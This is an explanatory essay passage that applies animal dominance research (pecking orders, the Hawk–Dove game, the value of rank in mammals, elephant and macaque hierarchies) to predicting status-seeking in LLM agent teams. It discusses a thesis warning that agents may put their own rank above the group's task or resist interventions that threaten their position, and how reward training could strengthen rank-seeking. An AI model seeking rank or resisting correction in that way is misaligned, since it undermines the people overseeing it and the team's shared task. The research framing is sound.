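# What animal dominance research implies for predicting status-seeking in AI agents

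## Dominance, status and two explanations of status-seeking in AI

A dominance hierarchy is a ranking of the animals in a group, based on which animal in each pair usually yields when the two come into conflict over food, a mate or a place to rest. Hens, chimpanzees, spotted hyenas and paper wasps all live in such hierarchies. Biologists have studied these hierarchies for about a century and have learned a good deal about how ranks arise, what high rank brings and which animals fight for it.

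An LLM agent is a large language model (a program that has learned to produce text) set up to take actions, often with tools, a memory and other agents to talk to. Researchers and companies now run dozens of these agents on a single job, where the agents divide the work, correct one another and share scarce resources. Whether they will also compete for status is an open question. Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, a master's thesis at Columbia University, warned that models pursuing status might put their own position ahead of the group's task, or resist interventions that threaten that position. There are two main explanations of why an agent might do this. The first is that it learned the behaviour from human writing. The second is that the behaviour helps the agent reach its goals or earned it reward in training. Research on animals bears mostly on the second explanation,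 because animals do not learn from human writing.

What either explanation has to explain depends on what "dominance" and "status" mean, and biologists argued about the first of those words for decades.

### Dominance as a relation between two

The Norwegian zoologist Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe began collecting data on chickens at the age of ten. He noted which hens pecked which at feeding time and found that he could rank them, from "despots" that pecked all the others down to hens that all the others pecked. He published these records in 1922 as a *Hackliste*, or pecking order. *The centennial of the pecking order* (Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022) recounts that he thought a moment's courage or luck, and not only strength, could decide which of two birds became dominant.

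Such a list suggests that despotism is a trait of the individual hen, an idea that researchers had trouble applying to monkeys and apes. Many primates have no signal as plain as a peck, so observers treated access to food or success in mating as signs of dominance. They then found that aggression, mating and access to food often did not go together. *Agonism and dominance in nestling birds* reports that some researchers came to suspect that observers had invented the hierarchies, while others wondered whether one animal's submission mattered more than the other's aggression.

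Drews (1993), in *The concept and definition of dominance in animal behaviour*, classified the competing definitions, some of which treated dominance as a property of individuals and others as an attribute of encounters between two individuals. Drews chose a definition of the second kind, which Strauss and colleagues treat as the basis of the modern field. Under this definition, one individual is dominant over another if it consistently wins their repeated contests and the other yields by default instead of escalating. A hen is therefore dominant only in relation to a particular hen, and may be subordinate to another.

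A dominance relationship is a stable pattern between two individuals in which one usually yields to the other in conflicts. A dominance hierarchy is the set of all dominance relationships in a group, so a flock of ten hens can have up to 45, one for each pair. A hierarchy is linear when a single order fits all its members, which is impossible if it contains a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A. If a coin toss settled each pair, three animals would form a cycle one time in four. Strauss and colleagues report that real hierarchies contain fewer cycles than chance would produce. Rank is an individual's position in a hierarchy.

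Individuals also differ in temperament. Researchers who study chimpanzees measure a personality trait that they call Dominance, which *Personality traits, rank attainment, and siring success* distinguishes from dominance rank. The trait is a broad, heritable disposition, and observers see chimpanzees high in it as decisive, persistent, bullying and stingy. Rank depends on who beats whom. *Assertive, trainable and older dogs are perceived as more dominant* points out that human psychology has historically treated social dominance as a trait, which may be why people so readily ask whether a language model "is dominant". A model may have something like this trait if it writes assertively whomever it addresses. But it can have a rank only among particular partners, so an agent that works alone has no rank.

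### Prestige, authority, leadership and leverage

Status is standing in a group. It can rest on dominance, prestige or an assigned office, and these sources work differently. Deference is yielding to another's claim, judgement or instruction because of the other's status.

Much of the material on agents comes from *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They had teams of copies of a language model work on long technical tasks. Each team shared a forum and had no roles, manager or assigned work. They analysed the posts from 707 runs with Qwen3.8-27B. One task was to find the hidden source of a groundwater contamination. An answer consisted of nine numbers, and each agent could submit one only every 120 seconds, so chances to submit were scarce.

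In one run with five agents, agent 2 and agent 4 submitted the same nine numbers and wasted a turn. Agent 2 then announced that it would pursue that line of search alone and told agent 4 to hold. Agent 4 agreed, and its submissions fell from 9.1 to 4.0 per 20 minutes. About fifty minutes later, agent 2 also took over the step that agent 4 had been waiting for, and agent 4 stood by again. These episodes resemble a small dominance relationship, since the same agent yielded both times in a conflict over something scarce, but they don't meet Drews's definition. Two episodes are too few to establish a stable pattern, agent 2 made no threat, and a team with a shared score has reason to avoid duplicate work regardless of which agent yields.

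Prestige is standing that others grant freely, without threat, because of a person's skill or knowledge. Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, explain it as an exchange. People learn by copying, and they do best to copy the most successful. Copying well requires spending time close to the skilled person, so learners offer deference in return for access. For example, a novice might do chores for a master craftsman in order to watch him work. Newcomers can then see who receives deference and work out whom to copy. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, in *Dominance in Humans*, associate prestige with admiration and approach, and dominance with fear and avoidance.

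The agents in Wang and colleagues' teams apparently granted little or no prestige to whoever was ahead. In the two tasks examined for this, the agent with the best score at the time received 17.5% of the agreements that agents addressed to one another and the same share of the rejections. Teammates read its posts a little more than average, at 1.26 times an equal share. They did copy successful solutions quickly. In one nine-agent run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a peer's new solution within ten minutes of its appearance on the forum. If Henrich and Gil-White are right that people defer to the skilled to gain access to their knowledge, this is roughly what one should expect, because agents on an open forum can get that knowledge without deferring to anyone.

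Assigned authority comes with an office. An officer outranks an enlisted airman regardless of what either has done. According to *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), surveys of LLM agent teams treat a hierarchy under a manager agent as the default, though it is not obviously a good one. Wang and colleagues found that ten-agent teams in which one agent assigned the work did worse than teams without a manager. Among people, an office can also bring other kinds of standing. Zeng and colleagues note that skill can lead to institutional power, which gives its holder coercive control over what others gain and lose, so one person may have both prestige and dominance.

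Leadership is directing what others do, and it need not involve threat or first claim on resources. The clearest demonstration comes from wild vulturine guineafowl in Kenya, which live in large groups with a steep hierarchy. In *Shared decision-making allows subordinates to lead when dominants monopolize resources*, Papageorgiou and Farine (2020) laid out patches of food small enough for a few birds to monopolise. High-ranking birds soon drove others off. Once about 13 excluded birds had gathered at the edge, one of them would walk away and the rest would follow. The dominant birds then left food that was still plentiful and hurried after the group. Excluded birds began 35 of the 41 departures. In the groups whose members the researchers could identify, the three highest-ranking males began none of the 33 departures. When food was too scattered for any bird to monopolise, high-ranking birds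 led more successfully. This may have reflected their sex more than their dominance, since males outrank all females in this species and a later study, *Compromise or choose*, found that influence over the group's movements was associated with sex, not dominance.

Agent 2 was a leader in this sense. Agent 4 had found the promising region of the search; eight minutes later agent 2 credited it, divided up the remaining work and began to set rules for everyone. When two teammates disagreed about one direction, agent 2 ran a single test and stated in advance what each result would mean. It wrote 31 of the run's 56 instructions to named teammates, who carried them out. Such leaders were rare; one agent gave most of the instructions from beginning to end in only five of the 707 runs. Agent 2's team finished fourth of the ten five-agent teams on its task.

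An animal can also have power because it holds something others want and cannot take by force, which biologists call leverage. In *Supply and demand determine the market value of food providers*, Fruteau, Voelkl and colleagues (2009) studied two groups of wild vervet monkeys in which only one low-ranking female could open a container of food. The others began to groom her more, relative to the grooming she gave. When the researchers let a second low-ranking female open a second container, the first lost part of this gain. *Kea, Nestor notabilis, achieve cooperation in dyads, triads, and tetrads* reports that, in these experiments, the trained females refused to open the container while any higher-ranking monkey was near, and the dominant animals learned one after another to wait outside a circle of about ten metres. The females' power did not come from high rank. In the groundwater task,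 every agent had some leverage of the same sort, because it controlled its own turns to submit and agent 2's plan needed them. The teammates simply used those turns as agent 2 asked.

### Having rank, deferring to rank and seeking rank

Status-seeking is acting to gain or keep status. An individual can have status without having sought it, and can defer to the status of others without wanting any of its own.

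Chimpanzees show how far having and seeking can come apart. Foerster, Franz and colleagues (2016), in *Chimpanzee females queue but males compete for social status*, reconstructed ranks over some four decades at Gombe in Tanzania, from 1,015 interactions among 44 females and 2,741 among 22 males. Many of these were pant-grunts, the call with which a chimpanzee acknowledges a superior. The researchers used Elo ratings, a method borrowed from chess. After each contest the winner's score rises by *k*(1 − *p*) and the loser's falls by the same amount, where *p* is the probability that the earlier scores gave to that result and *k* is a constant. A large *k* means that contests keep reshuffling the order. For males the best-fitting value was 137. For females it was practically zero: no challenge ever changed the order for long, and a female rose because females above her died. There was some jostling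 at the start, since 69% of females entered the hierarchy above at least one resident, and daughters with a living mother in the group entered highest. After that they waited. An old female at the top of this hierarchy has high rank, and her rank is no evidence that she ever challenged anyone for it. (Whether the males want rank itself, or only what it brings, is a further matter.)

Barkett ran a comparable experiment on language models. Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, one prompted as a senior expert and team leader and the other as a junior trainee, rated the same film review on a scale from 0 to 1. Each then saw its partner's rating and could revise its own, and Barkett counted a move of more than 0.01 towards the partner as deference. Over roughly 500 trials, the senior copy deferred in 24% and the junior in 59%. When the copies had equal labels, they deferred in 42.5% and 44.1%. Labels alone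 were therefore enough to give identical copies different standing and change how often they deferred.

The design gave neither copy an opportunity to seek status. The experimenter assigned the labels, each pair met for a single trial, and a cap of ten tokens (short pieces of text) limited the replies to bare numbers. A senior copy therefore had no way to defend its position, and a junior copy had no way to improve its own. The deference can also be explained without status, because the labels described expertise in the task itself and a sensible trainee gives weight to an expert's estimate. The thesis is meant to examine when models "pursue status and compete with each other", and its warnings are about models that do, but its data are about models that defer. An agent that defers readily is, if anything, less likely to seek status.

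### How training could produce status behaviour

An LLM agent comes out of several stages of training, and status behaviour could enter at any of them.

In pretraining, developers run an enormous body of writing through a neural network and adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Predicting well requires social knowledge, because in novels, emails and transcripts, trainees agree with surgeons, officers give orders and courtiers scheme for promotion. A model that has learned these patterns can continue any of them. Pretraining does not favour ambitious characters over obedient ones, because an accurate continuation counts the same for both.

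Post-training then shapes the model's conduct with examples, preferences and rewards. Developers supply example answers for the model to imitate, and people or other models compare pairs of answers so that training can move it towards the preferred kind. The model could easily learn deference at this stage. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* cites several studies in which models trained on human feedback tend to comply when an authoritative prompt corrects them, a habit that researchers call sycophancy. If raters preferred confident answers, training would make the model more assertive, though sounding assertive is different from trying to gain rank.

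In reinforcement learning, which is usually part of post-training, a model attempts a task many times, a scorer grades the attempts, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. This is the most likely source of actual status-seeking. If several agents train together, and those that direct the others or get hold of a scarce resource score higher, training will strengthen those behaviors, whether or not anybody intended it. Training will strengthen giving way instead if the whole team shares one reward and gets more done when members give way.

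After training, the people who deploy the model write its prompt, connect its tools and choose which other agents it works with. They can do this without changing the model's weights, but the prompt can still give the model a position of authority or a rival.

### The text account, the incentive account and role-play

On the text account, AI agents show status behaviour because they learned it from human writing. Barkett gives a version of this account, in which models may reproduce human hierarchies because they train on human text full of social patterns. If this is right, agents should respond to human cues such as titles, credentials and tone of voice, even when doing so brings no advantage.

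The incentive account holds that AI agents show status behaviour because it helps them reach their goals or earn reward in training. An agent might work out during a task that being in charge would help it finish. Rank is then an instrumental goal, which the agent pursues as a means to something else, rather than a terminal goal, which it pursues for its own sake. Alternatively, training might have strengthened rank-gaining behaviour without the agent reasoning about rank at all. In both cases, the behaviour should appear where position brings control over something useful, with or without human titles, and fade where position brings no benefit. The best-known objection comes from the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who argue that machines did not evolve and so have no drive to dominate.

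Incentives can also discourage ambition. *Demographic turnover can be a leading driver of hierarchy dynamics* notes that natural selection for risky status-seeking is weaker in queuing species, where animals rise by waiting. Wang and colleagues scored a team by the best submission of any member, so the score did not depend on who led, and leaders were rare. This result supports the incentive account only weakly, because the same model might lead just as rarely under any other scoring rule, and nobody has run that comparison on these teams.

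The two accounts can both be true. Text may supply the behaviours and reward may select among them, so the question for a particular agent is often how much each contributed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model fresh from pretraining takes charge of a group in 2% of its attempts (odds of 1 to 49). Attempts in which it takes charge score better, so each round of reinforcement learning multiplies those odds by 1.5. After ten rounds, the model takes charge in about 54% of attempts. A behaviour that began at one attempt in 10,000 would reach only 0.6% after ten rounds, and one that the model never tried could not grow. If taking charge did not improve the score, the rate would stay at 2%.

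A third explanation is that the agent may only be playing a role its prompt assigned. Developers rely on this ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes CAMEL, a system in which two agents solve a task by conversation, each given a role description in its opening prompt so that it stays in character. The ability to play a role presumably comes from text, so this explanation is related to the text account, but it differs in predicting that the behaviour will change when the role does. Barkett's senior and junior copies fit it closely, since the prompt assigned their roles and the gap between them almost vanished when the labels were equal. Agent 2 fits less well, because it took over the planning even though no prompt had made it a coordinator.

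## Why repeated contests over resources settle into ranks

If agents come to seek rank because it benefits them, predicting their behaviour starts with knowing when it does. Biologists have studied this question in animals for fifty years using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They began by asking why animals often hold back from fighting. Red deer stags have dangerous antlers, but rivals roar and walk side by side before they fight, and many contests end without a fight. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price argued that holding back benefits the individual, whereas the ethologist Konrad Lorenz had thought that animals do it for the good of the species.

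Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, trace part of this argument to Cold War theories of deterrence, which Price knew well. Maynard Smith and Price favoured "retaliator", a strategy that starts with harmless display and fights dangerously only if the opponent does. The Hawk–Dove game, which people often credit to their paper, came a little later and is the simplest way to see why animals yield.

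### The Hawk–Dove game

Two animals meet over a resource that is worth *V* to each of them, measured in its effect on how many offspring they leave. Each plays either hawk, which means fighting for the resource, or dove, which means retreating if the other attacks. *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict* gives the usual payoffs. Two hawks fight, and each has an even chance of winning *V* or suffering an injury that costs *C*. A hawk that meets a dove takes the resource unopposed. Two doves each get it half the time, without injury. With *V* = 4 and *C* = 10, the average payoffs are:

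| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Playing hawk | (*V* − *C*)/2 = −3 | *V* = 4 |
| Playing dove | 0 | *V*/2 = 2 |

If all animals played dove, each would average 2, but a single hawk among them would earn 4 and its descendants would spread. If all played hawk, each would average −3, and a lone dove would do better with 0. The population settles where neither choice beats the other. If animals play hawk with probability *p*, a hawk earns −3*p* + 4(1 − *p*) on average and a dove earns 2(1 − *p*). Both earn 1.2 when *p* = 0.4. The general solution is *p* = *V*/*C*, as long as the harm from injury, *C*, is greater than the value of the resource, *V*. If *V* is greater, every animal should fight.

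Maynard Smith and Price called such an outcome an evolutionarily stable strategy. When nearly all animals follow it, no rare alternative does better against them. If an alternative does equally well against them, it must do worse against itself than they do against it. This second condition matters here because an animal that always plays hawk also earns 1.2 against the mixture. But it earns −3 against another animal that always plays hawk, while an animal playing the mixture earns −1.2 against that same opponent.

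Injuries lower each animal's average from 2 to 1.2. In every meeting one animal gets the resource or the two share it, so a pair that never fought would average 2 each. But both play hawk in 16% of meetings (0.4 × 0.4), so each animal is the injured one in 8% of meetings, which lowers its average by 0.8.

The animals can avoid fighting if both follow a cue that settles who yields, such as which of them arrived first. One then plays hawk and the other plays dove, so neither gets hurt and the average payoff rises to 2. Neither gains by ignoring the cue. The animal that should yield would get −3 instead of 0 by fighting, and the one that should take the resource would get 2 instead of 4 by playing dove.

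### Why the loser yields

An average payoff of 2 can be divided very unequally. If the cue favours each animal half the time, both earn 2 in the long run, which is more than they earned without it. Rank is a cue that keeps favouring the same animal. The dominant earns 4 at every meeting and the subordinate earns 0, which is less than the 1.2 it would average in a population without a cue. The subordinate cannot choose to live in that population, though. It would prefer to win, but it yields because its opponent will fight, and fighting back would earn it −3 instead of 0.

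Real rivals also differ in strength. *Heuristics Facilitates the Evolution of Transitive Inference and Social Hierarchy* gives animal A's chance of beating animal B as 1/(1 + e^(−(*x*A − *x*B)/*a*)), where *x*A and *x*B are their fighting abilities. The smaller *a* is, the more reliably the stronger animal wins. If an animal's chance of winning is *q*, fighting an opponent that is sure to fight gains it *qV* − (1 − *q*)*C* on average. This is better than yielding only if *q* is greater than *C*/(*V* + *C*), which is 71% with the same numbers as before. An animal with an 80% chance of winning should therefore fight whether or not its rival does, and the rival should yield. For a starving animal that values the food at 20, the threshold falls to 33%.

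When neither rival's chance of winning exceeds 71%, either one can yield, and either arrangement is stable once both animals expect it. A weaker animal can therefore outrank a somewhat stronger one, as Schjelderup-Ebbe believed of his hens. *A Game-Theoretical Winner and Loser Model of Dominance Hierarchy Formation* reports that van Doorn and colleagues modeled animals of equal ability and found several stable outcomes, including one in which the winner of an early fight became dominant and one in which the loser did.

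Rivals can use a difference in strength only if they can detect it. Geoffrey Parker argued in 1974 that displays and pushing matches serve to show each animal who would win a serious fight. If so, contests should turn dangerous mainly when the rivals are so evenly matched that the milder stages don't show who would win. Leimar and McNamara report good support for this idea. In the cichlid fish *Nannacara anomala*, for example, males begin with displays that take little effort and reveal little, and move on to more demanding and informative behaviour only if they are closely matched. Some other species show no such clear stages. Biologists also dispute whether each animal compares its strength with its rival's, learns mostly about its own, or learns mostly about its rival's.

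A visible badge of rank that is easy to produce would let animals settle contests without even pushing each other. The black bib of the male house sparrow was the textbook example. *Meta-analysis challenges a textbook example of status signalling and demonstrates publication bias* combines published and unpublished data and finds that bib size is at best a weak and unreliable guide to a male's rank.

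Maynard Smith and Parker showed in 1976 that a cue could settle contests even if it had nothing to do with strength. Owners of a territory might always win simply because both sides treat ownership as decisive. The best-known apparent example in nature was the speckled wood butterfly, whose males hold patches of sunlight on the forest floor. In an early field experiment, the experimenter netted an owner, waited for another male to settle in the patch and then released the first. The new owner always won, which seemed to confirm the idea. But in later observations, returning owners usually recaptured their patches, and in a cage experiment, males persisted longer if they had recently met females near the territory. Leimar and McNamara conclude that owners usually win because they are stronger or value the place more.

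In a lasting group, the result of the last fight can serve as the cue. *Social competition and selection in males and females* describes the step from contests to ranks in these terms: animals in stable groups can often recognise each other, so they avoid another serious fight with an individual that has recently beaten them. The loser now yields by default, as Drews's definition of dominance requires. (Animals can also carry the effect of a win or a loss over to opponents they have never met.)

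### Benefits to the individual and to the group

Biologists have proposed three functions for hierarchies: they reduce injury, give high-ranking animals first access to resources, and keep the group in order. The Hawk–Dove model connects the first two. Average payoffs in the model rise from 1.2 to 2 when a cue replaces fighting, but this benefit to the group is a by-product of each animal acting in its own interest. A group in which every animal played dove would also average 2, but that pattern would break down as soon as one member played hawk.

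The best evidence for this reading comes from animals that don't hold back. If restraint served the group, we would expect it even when an individual had a great deal at stake. Newly emerged honeybee queens are probably related, but they fight to the death because at most one can inherit the colony. Male fig wasps that emerge inside the same fig also fight dangerously, and a comparison across species found worse injuries where fewer females emerge and males compete harder for mates. A male with no later chance to breed gains nothing by withdrawing. On this evidence, Leimar and McNamara consider it largely settled that the evolution of dangerous fighting depends less on the threat of retaliation than on what an animal can still expect from the rest of its life.

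The evidence that hierarchies reduce fighting is weaker than the logic suggests. Hens in a stable flock challenge each other less and can put more of their energy into eggs, which benefits both dominant and subordinate birds. However, *Fission–fusion processes weaken dominance networks of female Asian elephants* (de Silva, Schmid and Wittemyer, 2016) reports that, across species, linear hierarchies have no clear relation to how often animals fight. Feral horses have clear ranks and little aggression, while other ranked species fight a lot. Groups also don't need their dominant members to coordinate them, as Papageorgiou and Farine showed in guineafowl.

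That leaves priority of access, and here there is a large body of measurements.

### What rank is worth, and what it costs

Shivani, Huchard and Lukas (2022), in *The effect of dominance rank on female reproductive success in social mammals*, combined 444 estimates from 187 studies of 86 species. They put the estimates on a common scale that, at small values, is almost the same as a correlation coefficient. On this scale, 0 means that a female's rank is unrelated to her reproductive success, and positive values mean that high-ranking females do better. The estimates averaged 0.28 and ranged from −0.89 to 1.33.

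A correlation of that size accounts for only about 7% of the differences in success among females. That understates the relation a little, because luck and small numbers of offspring lower the correlation even when the underlying relation is perfect. To interpret the 0.28, the researchers simulated groups of twelve female macaques with an average of two offspring each. When success followed rank exactly, the correlation averaged 0.88. When only the top female reliably did best, it averaged 0.18, and when the top two did, 0.32. An average of 0.28 could therefore mean that rank matters a great deal at the very top and hardly at all below it, but a weaker advantage spread over the whole hierarchy could produce the same average.

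The true figure is probably lower. Shivani and colleagues estimate that a result with a p-value below 0.05 was about four times as likely to be published as one with a p-value above 0.50, and small studies gave the highest values. Researchers have also concentrated on species with obvious hierarchies. The figure stayed above zero even for the largest studies, so these biases do not account for all of it.

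The data also do not prove that rank causes the success, since a healthy female may both win contests and raise more young. The association was indeed stronger in species where rank depends on size or condition (0.38) than where it depends on support from relatives (0.24), although this difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for how closely related the species are. The 0.24 is stronger evidence that rank itself matters, because health has less effect on rank where daughters get it through their mothers' support, and high-ranking females there still do better.

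The benefit of rank varies greatly with the kind of society. In cooperative breeders such as meerkats, one dominant female usually does nearly all the breeding and the others help to raise her young. The average effect of rank in these societies was 0.58, compared with 0.25 in stable groups where many females breed. In those stable groups, the effect also shrank as the number of females grew, presumably because a dominant female cannot control so many rivals.

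Meerkats also show how risky the top position is. *Early growth, dominance acquisition and lifetime reproductive success* followed animals that stayed dominant for at least three months. Females raised from 0 to 72 pups to independence and males from 0 to 31. Those that held the position longer raised more, so winning it is worth little to an animal that soon loses it. Tenure ranged from less than a month to eight years, with a median of 14 months for females and 12 for males.

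In *The Effect of Social Rank on Reproductive Traits Depends on Rank Metric*, White, Höner and colleagues (2026) compared two measures of rank in spotted hyenas. Ordinal rank counts places from the top, so the third hyena is third whether the clan has ten members or fifty. Standardised rank places her relative to the size of the group. They found that the apparent benefit of high rank depends on both the measure and the aspect of reproduction studied, so a single number for the value of rank is a rough summary even within one species.

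All these figures except those for male meerkats are for females. Males can have more at stake in a fight. In red deer, bighorn sheep and many primates, a male's rank depends on his fighting ability, and a male that loses a fight immediately drops in rank and may have to leave the breeding group.

Both high and low rank have disadvantages. High-ranking great tits and pied flycatchers burn more energy at rest and so need more food, and top-ranking male baboons have high levels of stress hormones. Dominant toque macaques drive subordinates from feeding and sleeping places, and the subordinates grow less and die sooner. In mammals, at least among females, the disadvantages of high rank do not usually cancel its benefits. Shivani and colleagues found that high-ranking females generally did better on measures of breeding and survival, which already reflect those disadvantages.

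### Food that a few can keep for themselves

If high rank is beneficial because it gives access to resources, hierarchies should be steepest where animals can keep others away from those resources. (A hierarchy is steep when higher-ranking animals win nearly all their contests with lower-ranking ones, and shallow when they win only somewhat more than half.) The primatologist Carel van Schaik built this idea into a model of female primate societies in 1989, extending earlier work by Richard Wrangham. The model distinguishes contest competition, in which one animal excludes another from food, from scramble competition, in which each animal simply finds less because others have eaten some. Contests are possible when good food lies in small clumps, while scrambles occur when food is too scattered to guard. Within a group, only contest competition should produce clear ranks. Strong competition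 between groups should make relations within each group more equal because, on the usual reasoning, dominant females then need the others' help.

Some observations fit well, including those of the guineafowl at small, scattered patches of food. *Food competition and linear dominance hierarchy* (2003) found that rank among female chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast was related to winning contests over food but not to age.

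Researchers ran into trouble when they used diet as a proxy for how food is distributed. Leaf-eating primates fight about as often as fruit-eating ones, although the model predicts more fights over food among fruit-eaters because fruit grows in rich clumps and leaves are everywhere. Shivani and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they studied the value of rank. Fruit-eating mammals should have shown a strong effect but had the lowest average of any diet (0.21), and the differences between diets disappeared once the analysis accounted for kinship among species. Harsh climates made no difference either. Defenders of the model reply that diet is a poor guide to whether an animal can guard its food, and that researchers have to measure how the food is distributed.

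Gautam and Vidya (2023), in *Do food distribution and competitor density affect agonistic behaviour*, studied female Asian elephants at Kabini in southern India, where a reservoir shrinks in the dry season and exposes fresh grassland. They cut and weighed grass from hundreds of one-metre squares and recorded conflicts between identified females on video. The grassland held about three times as much grass as the nearby forest, and elephants crowded into it. As the model predicts for a large, rich patch, clans fought over it. Conflict occurred in 84 of 92 separate encounters between clans, although observers had rarely seen such conflict in a neighbouring forest. The model was less accurate within clans. Females clashed more in larger groups, but not where the grass was patchier over the few metres in which one female might displace another.

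### Elephants that can walk away

Another explanation for weak hierarchies is that subordinates can leave, and Asian elephants are the test case for this too. De Silva and colleagues compared females at Uda Walawe in Sri Lanka with African savannah elephants at Samburu in Kenya, where older females dominate younger ones. They recorded 75 dominance interactions among 74 Asian females during 1,923 hours of watching particular animals, plus incidental observations. The Kenyan study had recorded 264 among 66 females in 1,161 hours, even though it counted only aggression and the Sri Lankan study also counted signs of submission.

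The female Asian elephants did not form a clear order. De Silva and colleagues tested whether contest results within sets of three females fitted a single ranking more often than they would if each contest were decided at random. The African elephants' results did, even when the researchers cut the data to 75 interactions for a fair comparison, but the Asian elephants' results did not. Age still mattered in both species, since younger females beat older ones in only 19% of Asian contests and 8% of African ones.

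De Silva and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily elephants can leave. Uda Walawe has more rain, more predictable seasons and no predator that threatens an elephant, so a female with a young calf can leave rather than put up with a dominant neighbour. In the game, leaving is a third option, and a subordinate that gets 0 by yielding will take it whenever it would gain more from another place than it loses by travelling there.

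The evidence is thin because the behaviour is rare. Seventy-four females form 2,701 pairs, so 75 interactions could have involved fewer than 3% of them. Chelliah, a researcher not involved in the study, pointed out in Mongabay's *Asian elephant herds lack clear matriarchs, strict hierarchies* (2016) that elephants may also settle their relations through scents, slight changes of posture or sounds too low for people to hear.

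The results from Kabini raise a more serious difficulty. Asian elephants there also split up and regroup within hours, but an average female took part in more than one conflict an hour with members of her own clan. Ranks within clans are nevertheless weak. Gautam and Vidya conclude that freedom to split up does not weaken ranks by making conflict rare, the mechanism de Silva and colleagues had proposed. It might still weaken them if any two females spend too little time together to settle who yields. That cannot be the full explanation, though, because chimpanzees and spotted hyenas also split up and regroup, and both have clear ranks. A simpler possibility is that high-ranking females at Kabini had little reason to insist on their rank, because they did not feed better than others.

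Female orangutans come closest to having no hierarchy, because they seldom meet. *The cost of associating with males for Bornean and Sumatran female orangutans* reports average party sizes of 1.05 to 1.3 animals on Borneo and in eastern Sumatra, and 1.6 to 1.9 in western Sumatra, where fruit is more plentiful. Scattered fruit makes it harder for orangutans to feed together. Knott, Beaudrot and colleagues (2008), in *Female-Female Competition in Bornean Orangutans*, note that females have few competitive interactions because they live mostly alone, though other researchers have seen some direct contests. Males compete for females, whom a male can guard, and *Flanged males have higher reproductive success in a completely wild orangutan population* constructs a male dominance hierarchy from observations between 2008 and 2019. (Flanged males are the ones with large cheek pads.) So whether orangutans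 have ranks depends on their sex and what they compete for, and knowing that a species is solitary is not enough to predict it.

### Tolerant macaques and the effect of relatedness

Macaques show that a hierarchy can be mild. Primatologists place macaque species on a scale from despotic to tolerant. In despotic species, dominant females win almost every conflict and subordinates rarely retaliate. In tolerant species, subordinates often threaten or attack in return. Using 109 estimates from nine species, Shivani and colleagues found no consistent difference between despotic and tolerant species in how many more offspring high rank brought, though one would expect the advantage to be larger in despotic species. Nine species are too few to rule out a difference, but the result is a reason not to infer the benefits of rank from how harshly animals enforce it.

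Relatedness should have two opposing effects, making rivals yield more readily but also demand less. Suppose the rivals in the game are full sisters, and each counts half of her sister's payoff as her own because they share half their genes. Yielding to a sister who will fight is now worth 2 instead of 0, since half of the sister's 4 counts. Taking the resource from a sister who would have shared it now gains only 1 over sharing, instead of 2. Shivani and colleagues' data are mixed in a similar way. Rank mattered more among closer relatives in cooperative breeders, but slightly less among closer relatives in other groups.

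They had also expected rank to matter less in species whose females move to a new group to breed, because those females can choose where to live. It mattered more, at 0.46 compared with 0.26 for species whose females stay in the group they were born in. This counts against any simple rule that mobility produces equality. But moving once, at maturity, doesn't mean a female can leave after any quarrel, and one who has joined a group of strangers may lose a lot by leaving again.

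### When theory predicts ranks

Together, the models predict a hierarchy when all of the following conditions hold. None of them requires genes or a body, so one can look for them in a group of AI agents as well as in a flock.

1. Several individuals want the same thing, and one or a few of them can keep the others from it.
2. One individual's gain is at least partly another's loss. Shared genes soften this conflict among relatives, and a shared score would do the same among agents.
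3. Fighting costs at least one of the rivals more than it can expect to win. Otherwise they will fight over each resource afresh.
4. The same individuals meet repeatedly, and they can recognise each other or read some cue, such as size, that tells both of them who should yield.
5. Leaving, or finding the same thing elsewhere, costs a subordinate more than yielding does.

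## How ranks form, hold and are passed on, in animals and in reward-trained agents

These conditions help predict where a hierarchy will form, but not which animal will end up on top or why the members so often fall into a single line. Chase and Lindquist (2016), in *The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies*, give a formula for how often such a linear hierarchy would appear if a coin toss settled each pair. A group of *n* animals has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and therefore 2^(*n*(*n* − 1)/2) possible sets of results, of which only *n*! are linear. That is 24 in 64 for four animals and 720 in 32,768, or about 2%, for six. Yet linear hierarchies are common in groups of fewer than eight or ten insects, fish, birds, mammals and human children. The results of different pairs must therefore be connected. The connection could be a lasting difference between the animals, such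 as size, or an effect of one contest on the next.

### Winning, losing and watching

A winner effect occurs when a win makes an animal more likely to beat other opponents, including ones it has never met. In a loser effect, a defeat makes further defeats more likely. Leimar and McNamara describe such effects as common but not universal. Both effects differ from dominance. In *Agonism and dominance in nestling birds*, an animal that becomes aggressive towards others in general because of a run of wins is called a trained winner, whereas a dominance relationship depends on individual recognition.

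The biologist Lee Dugatkin used computer simulations to find out what kind of hierarchy winner and loser effects would produce. *Individual recognition, dominance hierarchies and winner and loser effects* (Dugatkin and Earley, 2004) summarises the results for animals that cannot tell one another apart. Winner effects always produced a strictly linear hierarchy. Loser effects always produced a clear top animal but left the order below it unclear, presumably because animals that had lost soon stopped fighting, before they had settled their ranks. But when the simulated animals could recognise one another, neither effect changed how often a linear hierarchy formed. Dugatkin and Earley call this paradoxical, because biologists had long thought that recognition stabilises hierarchies. A possible reason is that an animal that remembers how it fared against each rival relies less on a general impression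 of its own strength.

Animals can also learn from fights they only watch. A bystander effect occurs when an onlooker changes its estimate of the winner or loser before meeting either. *Integrating behaviour, physiology, and immune response to social stress in fish* reports that some fish infer rank by watching others interact. In Dugatkin's simulations, when onlookers only raised their opinion of winners, the group had a clear lowest-ranked animal but an unclear order above it. When they only lowered their opinion of losers, no hierarchy formed. When direct and bystander effects were combined, for either wins or losses, the whole group formed a linear hierarchy.

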